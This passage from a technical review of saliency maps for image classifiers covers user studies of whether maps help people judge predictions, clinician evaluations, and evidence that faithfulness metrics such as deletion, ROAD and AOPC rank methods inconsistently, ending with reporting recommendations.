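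- a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate network that had no access to the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly.

A third of the test photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial images, altered slightly to make the classifier fail. These are the average scores, in percent:

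| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Similar training photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped users significantly more than Grad-CAM or the heatmap that ignored the classifier. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so Grad-CAM gave these users no detectable advantage over a heatmap that only showed where the main object was.

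On dog breeds, no aid improved average accuracy, and Extremal Perturbations and the similar photographs significantly lowered it. Lay people often can't tell similar breeds apart. The heatmaps marked much of the dog without picking out the feature that distinguished its breed, and the similar photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the right one. Since two-thirds of the labels were wrong, anyone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67 percent, more than any group averaged on dogs.

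Maps look more useful when the results are weighted to match the ordinary mix of easy and hard photographs, without adversarial images. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted every prediction above a fixed confidence was right 80.79 percent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79 percent, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77 percent. But the heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier produced a similar gain, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object. On dog photographs, people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the rule, and only people shown similar photographs did slightly better.

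Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM got 68.00 percent right, and the six who used similar photographs got 76.67 percent. The result agrees with the main study but adds little evidence, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time even if all 330 answers were independent.

They also checked whether localisation scores predict which maps help. For the correctly labelled photographs, they correlated three scores with how often users judged each photograph correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for the IoU of Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet. For the same maps, the correlation was 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for box localisation. All the other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

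The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people saw each combination of photograph and map. Suppose people's real success rates averaged 75 percent and varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With two answers per photograph, a true correlation of 0.37 would be measured as about 0.22. The analysis also left out the classifier's mistakes, so it can't show whether better localisation helps people catch them.

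Nguyen and colleagues left Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP maps out of the main study after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The choice of methods therefore depended on how their maps looked, and the results don't show whether people can learn anything from a noisy map.

### Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three methods by user performance, user ratings and mathematical metrics. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom worked with maps from one method. The experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier and 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

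For each class, participants went through these steps:

1. They looked at three photographs and their maps.
2. They estimated what percentage of photographs of that class the network classified correctly.
3. They predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

After all 12 classes, participants rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in the maps and the classifier. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best on the ratings and performance, because they expected people to prefer edges to surfaces.

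| Measure | Better value | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the map (1 to 5) | higher | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
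| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | lower, as reported | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the model's confidence as the test inserts pixels. Average sensitivity is a stability score.

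No method was best on all three kinds of evidence. The ratings did not differ significantly between methods. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users, but not significantly fewer than Guided Backpropagation users. But Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven metrics, Grad-CAM on two, and LIME on one.

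The disagreement may be wider than this count suggests. Kares and colleagues treated lower sparseness scores as better, but the Quantus code they used computes the Gini index, which rises as a map becomes more compact. Guided Backpropagation also had the most compact maps by entropy, and Grad-CAM had the least compact. If higher sparseness scores count as better, Guided Backpropagation leads on five metrics and Grad-CAM only on insertion.

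Kares and colleagues then asked whether, within each method, classes whose maps scored better on the metrics were easier to judge. The table shows how many percentage points the error in estimated accuracy changes when a metric rises by 1. The second column gives the expected sign if the metric tracks usefulness, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Metric | Expected sign | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
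|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | − | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54* |
| Deletion | + | 2.36 | 43.43* | 24.32* |
| Monotonicity | − | −5.53 | 32.37* | −0.86 |
| Sparseness (Gini) | − | 13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |
| Entropy | + | −15.26* | 9.03* | −1.38 |
| Average sensitivity | + | −305.60* | −1.63 | −95.04* |
| Share inside the box | − | −13.80* | −17.78* | −5.38 |

For example, when a Guided Backpropagation map's deletion score is 0.1 lower, people's estimates are about 4.3 points closer to the truth. Deletion and the share inside the box have the expected sign for all three methods. Less stable maps went with better estimates, contrary to what Kares and colleagues expected. They reported that most metrics were inversely related to understanding, but if sparseness is taken to mean the Gini index, seven of the 12 significant results have the expected sign.

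None of these results is very secure, because each metric has only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, and some classes are probably easier to judge for reasons unrelated to the maps, so the asterisks overstate the certainty of the results.

The way the maps were displayed may also explain Grad-CAM's advantage in user performance. Participants saw its maps laid over the clear photograph, while LIME's had a faint photograph behind them and Guided Backpropagation's had none. Everyone could see the original photograph just above the map, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it doesn't show that even Grad-CAM helped.

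Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. That would be a poor choice, because an auditor needs to know why the network chose a class, and Guided Backpropagation maps barely change when a different class is being explained.

### Learning to predict a classifier

A stricter test removes the map before people answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people and trained them to predict a classifier's output. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its output for seven new photographs without maps, and repeated the exercise twice more. The maps could help only if people learned a rule from them that carried over to new photographs.

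The usefulness of a method after $K$ training examples is the accuracy of people trained with its maps, divided by the accuracy of people trained without maps:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{prediction matches the classifier} \mid \text{maps in training})}{P(\text{prediction matches the classifier} \mid \text{no maps})}$$

The final score summarises this ratio over the three sessions, and a score of 1 means no benefit. The three tasks each used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The third confused two ImageNet classes, kit fox and red fox. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the predictions shown were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. A control group saw a heatmap of visually striking areas, made without the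 classifier.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The asterisks mark methods that did significantly better than no map. In the last husky session, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1 percent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9 percent for people trained without maps. The control map's score shows that having a heatmap was not enough to produce this large improvement.

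The best method depended on the task. Gradient maps barely helped people notice the background but were among the best for leaves, where the useful clues were details such as veins and edges. A coarse Grad-CAM map may be ideal for pointing to a patch of snow but less so for a leaf vein. Nguyen and colleagues unfortunately dropped the noisy methods, even though both gradients and Integrated Gradients helped people learn in the leaf task.

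Colin and colleagues compared these results with faithfulness, which they measured as 1 minus the deletion score. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. The least useful methods for the huskies and leaves were among the best on deletion. They concluded that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make maps less useful.

The results show that a good deletion score doesn't predict usefulness, but they are limited evidence about faithfulness, because each task included only six methods and deletion measures faithfulness imperfectly. The husky task suggests that some faithfulness is necessary, since people could hardly have learned the background rule from a map that hid the background.

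None of the maps helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that this failure was explained neither by the maps' faithfulness nor by their complexity, measured by how well they compressed. The visual similarity between the highlighted parts of the two classes was a better predictor. A map can show that the classifier relied on an ear, but not whether a pointed or a rounded ear counted as evidence for a red fox. This explanation is plausible and would also fit the poor results on dog breeds, but it comes from comparing only three tasks that differed in many other ways.

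### Trust in wrong predictions

A convincing map can make a wrong prediction more believable, even if the map is faithful. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and Grad-CAM highlighted the bird. The classifier may really have relied on the bird, even though it got the species wrong. A reader who expects a sound decision to rest on the main object may therefore accept the label without checking further. The similar photographs were more useful in this case because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack.

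Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe a similar problem. If a network predicts "grass" but its map covers a beagle, people will probably think it predicted "beagle". In their experiment, people judged only whether a map matched the object. They were more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, and they preferred maps with values close to the minimum or maximum. The way a map was drawn also affected their answers, even though the underlying numbers were the same.

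In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how often people believe predictions that come with an explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three classifiers that produce their own explanations. They hid the class names so that people had to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

With Grad-CAM, participants accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions about birds, but also 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, participants would judge 52.6 percent of the bird predictions and 57.8 percent of the ImageNet predictions correctly, compared with 50 percent by guessing. With each of the other three explanations, they accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong bird predictions, but still more than half.

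In a harder version, participants saw maps for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one. For birds, they chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time with Grad-CAM when the classifier was right, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. The maps therefore helped least when the classifier was wrong, which is when people most needed help. As in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, localisation scores were not a useful guide, since three of them had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions.

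*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers, and for changing how some classifiers present their evidence. These objections mostly concern classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored examples. They matter less for Grad-CAM in the four-way choice, where each answer was right or wrong.

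A more serious limitation is that HIVE had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and that group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People may accept most predictions even without an explanation, so 67.2 percent doesn't show that Grad-CAM raised their trust. Nguyen and colleagues did include such a group. On adversarial photographs of dogs, where every label was wrong, people who saw only the classifier's confidence caught the most errors. Adding a heatmap or similar photographs tended to make people agree with the classifier.

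According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without evaluating its content. The paper cites an experiment in which people handled a model's wrong predictions best under the conditions they trusted and liked least. If this is common, choosing explanations by their trust ratings can favor the less helpful ones.

Some researchers still evaluate maps by such ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how much each map made them trust the classification and whether it told them enough to understand the decision. High trust is desirable only if the classification is right. HIVE also suggests that people overrate their understanding. Participants rated theirs 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their results, and several said they had expected to do better.

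### Results with clinicians

Experts in the subject of the images might get more out of a map than lay people do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution maps were the most common kind of explanation, used in 37 studies. About two-thirds of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight to have a low risk of bias.

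Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but some of these compared an AI system plus explanations with no AI at all. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent after a SmoothGrad map was added. The review counts this as a positive result, although nearly all of the gain came from the prediction and the map's contribution was not statistically significant. When the maps prompted neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31 percent of the changes were wrong.

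Other careful studies also found little benefit. Forty-five emergency physicians who used Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays in their daily work did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI advice. The researchers had designed those heatmaps by hand, so the result can't be due to flaws in a particular attribution method. An eye-tracking study found that physicians looked no more closely at the explanation when the advice was unsafe.

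Exceptions included a study at three medical centres, where diagnoses improved significantly, and two small studies, with nine and four clinicians, that also reported gains. Explanations based on similar cases had more consistent results than heatmaps, in line with what Nguyen and colleagues found on ImageNet. In one study, such explanations raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) compared AI predictions alone with predictions plus saliency maps for diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces. Clinicians found the support most useful when it matched their reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall performance. A map that confirms a doctor's view may be reassuring, but it gives the doctor no reason to reconsider a mistaken diagnosis.

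### The case for readable maps

A map's appearance still matters despite these dangers. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it. Any useful map has to leave something out so that people can read it.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared maps by showing 62 people photographs of happy and angry faces. Each photograph at first showed only the 5 percent of pixels that a map rated highest, then gradually more, up to 60 percent. People recognised the expressions best with Guided Backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with plain gradients. The differences were largest when about 15 percent of the pixels were visible. When the researchers gave the same masked photographs to the classifier,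 its accuracy produced no clear ranking of the methods.

They took this as evidence that automatic scores don't reflect what is useful to people. However, the task was to recognise the face, which doesn't require knowing anything about the classifier. Guided Backpropagation largely redraws the photograph, so the face stays recognisable. An edge detector might have done as well, but the experiment had no such baseline. The result is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation maps are easy to read and gradient maps are hard to read, but it doesn't show that either helps people understand a classifier.

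A map can also be easy to read when the reason it shows is implausible. In the husky task, the classifier relied on the background, which is an implausible way to recognise a wolf. Grad-CAM was the most useful method there because it let people see that unexpected reason at a glance. Choosing maps because they highlight the animal would have hidden the fault that people needed to find. Smoothing a map or laying it over the photograph can also make it easier to read.

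## Whether the scores agree with one another

Deletion scores are poor predictors of how well people perform with a map, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found insertion and μ-fidelity no better. Since 2019, researchers have also run a more basic test, whether a score gives consistent results, and most faithfulness scores did badly. A score often ranks the same methods differently from one photograph to the next, and one score can rank a method first while another ranks it last.

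### How researchers test a score

Psychologists distinguish the reliability of a test from its validity. A reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what its designers want it to measure. To check validity, researchers need to know the correct maps, which they do only in special cases such as networks with weights set by hand. They can check reliability on any model:

- Rank the attribution methods separately on each image, and see whether the rankings match.
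- Apply several scores to the same maps, and see whether they favour the same ones.
- Score maps known to be bad, such as random values or an edge detector's output, and see whether they come last.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Besides Spearman's version, researchers use Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

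Krippendorff's alpha compares many rankings at once:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose three methods rank A, B, C on one image and A, C, B on another. The squared differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Two ranks drawn at random from the six have an average squared difference of 1.6, so alpha is $1 - 0.67/1.6 = 0.58$. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha almost equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings on two random images.

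### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater of the attribution methods. They used a small convolutional network that classified 86 percent of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly. They compared plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, with a Sobel edge detector as a baseline. Deep Taylor decomposition is a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives only positive values.

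For AOPC, they removed 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, and replaced them with either the average colour or random colours. They also calculated a faithfulness correlation. These are the values of alpha:

| Score | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
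| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value was well below that. With five maps, a rank correlation of 0.5 means, for example, that the first and third maps swap places and so do the fourth and fifth. Even the highest figure was partly due to the edge detector, which regularly ranked near the bottom under MoRF and so made the rankings look more consistent.

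A low alpha matters most to someone judging a single map. The study's averages over 10,000 images were very precise, so they showed which method scored better on average, but they could not predict which would do better on the next photograph.

The average scores also contradicted each other across the two removal orders. Under MoRF, gradient times input came first with the average colour and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. Under LeRF, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. The edge detector's success is strong evidence that the LeRF scores reflected something other than faithfulness here.

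Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. Edge-like maps give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and filling those areas with the average colour removes little information. Under MoRF, the same filling makes edge-like maps score worse, because it changes the contrast of an edge without erasing it.

The other reason is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP produce negative values, and LeRF removes the most negative pixels first. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 99 percent on 59 percent of the images, so it had little room to rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 80 percent, both methods beat a random order under LeRF.

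Within each method, the correlation between MoRF and LeRF scores across images ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. If these figures use the raw AOPC values, a positive correlation means the two scores tend to disagree, since higher is better under MoRF and lower is better under LeRF. It would mean that some predictions weaken quickly whatever the order of removal, and that both scores partly measure how fragile a prediction is.

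Tomsett and colleagues warn that they tested only one model on one task. Their results show that these scores can be unreliable, but not that they always are. They recommend repeating the checks on any new model.

### Larger comparisons

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to 14 methods and eight datasets, with 256 images from each dataset. Alpha was again low for most scores, and most pairs of scores correlated weakly. Scores were most consistent on the simplest images, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No score was the most consistent on every dataset.

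Unlike Tomsett and colleagues, they found that MoRF and LeRF largely agree, and recommended running only one to save time. They measured the raw class score, while Tomsett and colleagues measured a probability. That may explain part of the difference, because a raw score has no upper limit and can still rise when a confident network loses evidence against its prediction.

The choice of filling for removed pixels also seemed to matter little. On ImageNet, deletion scores using the average colour had a correlation of 0.87 with those using a blurred filling and 0.85 with those using random values. Insertion scores were less stable, with correlations of 0.89 for the blurred filling and 0.54 for random values.

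Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fillings. For Pixel Flipping, a version of deletion, Kendall's tau between the rankings of methods under two different fillings was sometimes below 0.2. Only Selectivity, which removes square patches, stayed above 0.85. The two findings are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues compared images within each method, while Stassin and colleagues compared the average scores of different methods. If black pixels easily disrupt the model's prediction for a photograph, grey ones probably do too, even if changing the filling reorders the methods.

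Stassin and colleagues also included three dummy maps: random values, a Sobel filter and a bright spot in the centre. They tested 14 scores on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. No faithfulness score consistently ranked all three dummies badly. With ResNet-50, Pixel Flipping and Selectivity ranked the random map well. A likely cause is that scattered black dots, wherever they fall, make a photograph unlike those the network was trained on, which would also improve the scores of grainy gradient maps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also reports that removal scores often can't distinguish a random ranking from a real method.

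The dummy methods also revealed faults in other families of metrics. The Sobel filter scored among the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate, which measures stability. Random maps also did well on the weight test, as expected.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built the largest of these benchmarks, LATEC. It covers 17 methods, 20 scores and 7,560 combinations of data, model, method and score, using ordinary images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape). The table gives some of the faithfulness rankings for images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). The last column averages all 11 faithfulness scores.

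| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Infidelity | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 8.0 |
| LIME | 14 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 |

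Guided Backpropagation ranked first on faithfulness correlation and last on ROAD, so a researcher who reported only one of these scores could conclude that it was either the best method or the worst. The six best methods on ROAD all used class activation maps or attention weights, which usually produce coarse maps. That fits the earlier finding that blurring a map tends to improve its ROAD score.

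Klein and colleagues then tested whether the ranks a method received from different scores varied less than random ranks would. For faithfulness scores on images, the ranks varied less in 44 percent of cases, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. The share was 100 percent for Expected Gradients and zero for occlusion. On ResNet-50, with 14 methods ranked, the standard deviation of a method's ranks across faithfulness scores averaged 3.35 places, and it would be about 4 for random ranks.

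Compactness scores agreed in every case, but mainly because their calculations are nearly the same. Stassin and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of at least 0.94 between entropy and Gini sparseness. The scores don't depend on where the bright pixels are, so Grad-CAM maps scored among the less compact in LATEC, although Klein and colleagues thought the maps looked simpler and less noisy than most.

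### Stable scores can still be wrong

MetaQuantus, a tool for testing scores, alters the image or the network's weights and measures how much a score changes. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, require a good score to stay nearly the same after a small alteration that leaves the prediction intact, and to change after a large one that changes the prediction. They combine four measurements into a mark from 0 to 1.

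On ImageNet, Pixel Flipping scored 0.698, the weight test 0.697, the pointing game 0.537 and faithfulness correlation 0.480. One of the four measurements behind each score, how often a method keeps its rank after small changes to the image, is more informative than the total. Methods kept their rank in 71 percent of cases under Pixel Flipping but only 34 percent under faithfulness correlation. The experiment compared three methods, so random rankings would match about a third of the time.

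One of the measurements behind each mark is a p-value, which averages about 0.5 if harmless changes raise a score as often as they lower it. A mark of 1 is therefore not a realistic target, and the differences between marks are more informative than how far each falls short of 1.

Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures reliability, not validity. The distinction matters because Pixel Flipping was the better of the two faithfulness scores here, yet it gave a random map a good ranking in the dummy test. A strongly biased score can be very consistent, because the bias favours the same maps every time.

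The benchmarks are also not fully independent. MetaQuantus and the dummy test both use Quantus code for their scores, and LATEC builds on it. The Quantus guidelines warn that the original authors have not verified these implementations, and that some papers omit settings or even the exact formula. A mistake in the shared code could appear in all three studies.

### Which conclusions carry over

According to Klein and colleagues, rankings usually carry over from one dataset or network to another if the data are similar, with the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation as the main exceptions. Gevaert and colleagues are more pessimistic and advise testing methods separately for each application. Their datasets were more varied, from digits 28 pixels wide to photographs 224 pixels wide. By most scores, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which takes less computation, on 60 to 80 percent of ImageNet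 images, but DeepLIFT usually won on MNIST.

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranked near the top on faithfulness and stability. The evidence for this recommendation is good for images but weaker elsewhere. On point clouds, Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. They also chose the attribution methods' settings by looking at the maps, which may have favoured settings that produce attractive maps.

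Some well-known results did not hold under a different score. Squared and variance-based versions of SmoothGrad did far better than other methods in the original ROAR study, but Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad. LIME's results differed between studies even on the same scores. It came last on both deletion and insertion in LATEC but had beaten Grad-CAM on both in the experiments that introduced them. LIME depends heavily on how the image is divided into regions, so the two studies may have tested rather different versions of it.

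The best-supported conclusion is that no attribution method leads on every faithfulness score. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, also found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. LIME's low average in LATEC is fairly consistent across scores, but the earlier experiments found the opposite, so it is unsafe to generalise.

### Transformers and vision-language models

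Rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably apply to transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks of both kinds. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the best pointing-game results on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. Tests with exact object outlines instead of boxes showed that most of the apparent advantage came from the boxes being too easy to hit. Attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, produced stable but poorly localised maps.

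Faithfulness correlation barely separated the methods in that study. *HiLRP* (2026) reports the same result for a benchmark of ten networks and attributes this to the networks' design. If a transformer is robust to missing patches, removing a highly rated region hardly changes its output, so the correlation has little change to measure.

This account is plausible. *HiLRP* also objects that methods that localise the marked object accurately score no better than those that localise it poorly, but this is a fault only if the network relies on that object.

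For models that answer questions about pictures, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight methods using ordinary insertion and its magnitude-aligned version, MAS. On correctly answered questions from one benchmark, the paper's own method, VTRACE, came first on both insertion (0.603) and MAS (0.466), but the order below it changed. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, was second on insertion (0.560) but fifth on MAS (0.389). Because MAS includes the insertion score, VTRACE's first place on both is weaker evidence than first place on two independent scores would be.

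### Noise and different questions

Two scores can disagree because at least one is noisy or because they measure different things. Using more images or random samples reduces only the disagreement caused by noise.

Repeating a measurement helps to tell these causes apart. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of two scores with repeats of themselves, classical test theory gives

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

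If both scores have a repeat correlation of 0.5, their observed correlation will only be about 0.5 even if they measure the same thing. If both have a repeat correlation of 0.9 and their observed correlation is 0.1, the true correlation is about 0.11, so noise can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

Gevaert and colleagues repeated a correlation-based score 100 times on each of 256 images. On large photographs, the scores varied a lot between repeats when random sets of single pixels were removed, and much less when whole regions were removed. AOPC with a fixed filling gives the same number every time, so its low alpha must come from real differences between images or from biases that affect some images more than others.

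Scores can also disagree because the maps explain different things. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies maps along two dimensions. The first is whether a map explains why the model chose one class, or why it chose that class over another. The second is whether the map concerns a narrow class, such as "husky", or a group, such as "dog".

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.60 for "husky" and 0.30 for "malamute", a similar breed. The table shows what happens after removing either of two parts of the dog:

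| Part removed | Husky | Malamute | Fall in husky | Malamute minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Eyes | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Deletion scores a map that highlights the husky's fur above one that highlights its eyes, because removing the fur lowers the husky probability more. The eye map is also correct, since the eyes made the network rank husky above malamute, but deletion doesn't test that comparison.

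Elisha and colleagues propose four scores for the neglected questions. For a map meant to show why the model prefers class $p$ to class $q$, they black out the top share $s$ of the pixels and calculate

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_s\big[f_q(x_s) - f_p(x_s)\big]$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability and $s$ runs from 10 to 90 percent. Higher is better. Here are their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, along with ordinary deletion. IIA extends Integrated Gradients to the network's inner layers.

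| Method | CCS (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 11.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 14.73 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 14.59 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 20.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 18.45 |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.8, so asking a different question changed the order only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers adapted the methods to each question, and three of the four researchers also helped invent IIA. Their classification explains why scores could legitimately disagree, but these results don't show that it accounts for much of the actual disagreement. Known biases, such as ROAD's tendency to give smooth maps better scores, could also explain it, and neither more data nor a clearer question would remove them.

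When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, and then that both use the same reference and represent missing features the same way. Next, researchers should measure the approximation error by rerunning each method with more samples or steps. It makes sense to call the disagreement real only if the maps still differ after these checks. The same sequence works for scores, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that the result can also depend on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one.

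### What a comparison should report

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Their example is Integrated Gradients on an ImageNet classifier:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50, raw score of the predicted class |
| Features and display | individual pixels |
| Reference | a heavily blurred copy of the image |
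| Meaning of a missing feature | the pixel takes its value from the reference |
| Path or sampling | a straight line in 200 steps |
| Mathematical guarantees | for instance, the values sum to the change in the score |
| Approximation error | under 1 percent, compared with 2,000 steps |
| Randomisation test | passes when layers are scrambled in turn |
| Faithfulness and stability | insertion 0.74, maximum sensitivity 0.18 |
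| Known weaknesses | saturation, and unnatural images along the path |

The checklist makes a map reproducible, but it asks for too little about the scores. An insertion score of 0.74 could be excellent or mediocre, depending on what a random ranking would get on the same images. A study that compares methods should also report:

- the filling, the number of pixels removed at each step, and whether the curve shows a probability or a raw score
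- results for a random map, an edge map and a random map blurred to match the smoothness of the methods under test
- at least two scores that test different claims, chosen before seeing the results
- the spread across images and, for random procedures, across repeated runs.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest choosing scores with a small pilot study. On ImageNet, they ran every score on 64 images, discarded those with an alpha below 0.3, and kept scores that correlated weakly with one another. This saves computation, but a consistently biased score would pass, so it is safer to first discard scores that are high for dummy maps and then look at alpha.

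They also recommend reporting the share of images on which one method beats another. An average can hide whether a method wins slightly on nearly every image or by a large margin on a few, and someone who has to act on a single map needs to know which.
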